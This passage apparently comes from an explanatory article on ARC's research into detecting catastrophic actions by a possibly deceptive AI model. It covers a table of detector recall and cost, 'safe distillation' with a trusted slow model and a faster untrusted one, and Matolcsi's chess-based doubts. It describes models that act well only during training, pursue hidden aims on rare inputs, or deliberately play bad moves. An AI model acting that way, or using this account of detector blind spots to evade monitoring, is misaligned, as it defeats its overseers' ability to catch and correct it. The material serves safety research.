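| Low | Near-perfect on every kind of catastrophe | Yes | Small: mainly for copies of M that run without the filter |
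| High | Near-perfect on every kind | Yes | Large, unless a cheap first check has nearly the same recall |
| Low or high | Near-perfect on every kind | No | Large: helps developers decide whether to use M at all |
| Low or high | Low, but above zero on every kind | Yes or no | Can expose a deceptive model, although a filter would miss most catastrophes |
| Low or high | Zero on a kind that M would choose | Yes or no | None for that kind, and a filter would miss it too |

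A weaker model that judges a much more capable M most likely belongs in one of the last two rows. The value of ARC's approach then depends less on how burdensome filtering is than on whether the detector has some chance of catching each kind of catastrophe.

### Getting a fast detector from a slow one

If developers had a slow, reliable detector, they could try to train a small, fast model to agree with it, using its labels on many of M's outputs. But if M acts on its aims once in a billion inputs, a training set of a million outputs would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing an example. The small model would learn to copy the slow detector on harmless plans and on whatever catastrophes the developers had invented, but its recall on M's real ones would be unknown.

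ARC studies a simpler version of this problem called safe distillation. A trusted model, T, solves a set of tasks by reasoning at length. Developers train a smarter model, U, to solve the same tasks much faster, but they worry that U might give good answers only during training. ARC wants a method that takes about as long as U and detects when U's answer differs from the one T would have given.

This is a special case of building a fast catastrophe detector. If each task has a single safe answer, the slow detector can compute T's answer and compare it with U's. T also defines what counts as abnormal, so researchers don't have to distinguish harmless novelties from dangerous ones.

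There is some reason to think T's answer can be predicted without running T. U has learned to solve the tasks T solves, so the information needed for the prediction should be somewhere in U's computation. Matolcsi recalls that the vague plan was to look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T, and use them to predict T's answer even if U gave a different one.

Matolcsi doubts that having T helps. In his example, U is a very good chess program and T is minimax, which chooses a move by searching every possible continuation of the game and takes exponentially long. To detect when U deliberately plays a bad move, researchers would need to explain why U and T usually choose the same one, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of the minimax algorithm. U may judge a position from patterns in the pieces, while T compares the outcomes of a vast number of games.

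The example is extreme, because no computer could run minimax on a whole game of chess. A detector that needs 20 times as much compute as M would be slow, but researchers could at least run it on selected cases. However, Matolcsi expects the same difficulty when U answers in one pass and T reasons in words, and expects it to be worse if the models can also search the web or consult people. He concludes that researchers would still have to use a set of normal examples to recognise abnormal behaviour, as they would without T.

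ARC had also hoped to use a slow detector to find which parts of M to explain. Researchers would trace the detector's output back through its computation to the parts of M that affect it, and ignore the rest. Matolcsi writes that ARC had no actual plan for doing this. In a 2026 reply to his post, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the group no longer expected to need such a method, because it now aims to explain everything a model has learned about purely computational tasks.

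The reply also uses chess. ARC had once expected to treat some facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities that needed no explanation. It now thinks an estimator should be able to estimate how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out many games would. This would explain U's play but not why U agrees with minimax. That explanation could still help with safe distillation if a deliberately bad move came from a different part of U's computation than its usual moves. Researchers could then look for that difference without running T, and this would support Matolcsi's view that the slow model adds little.
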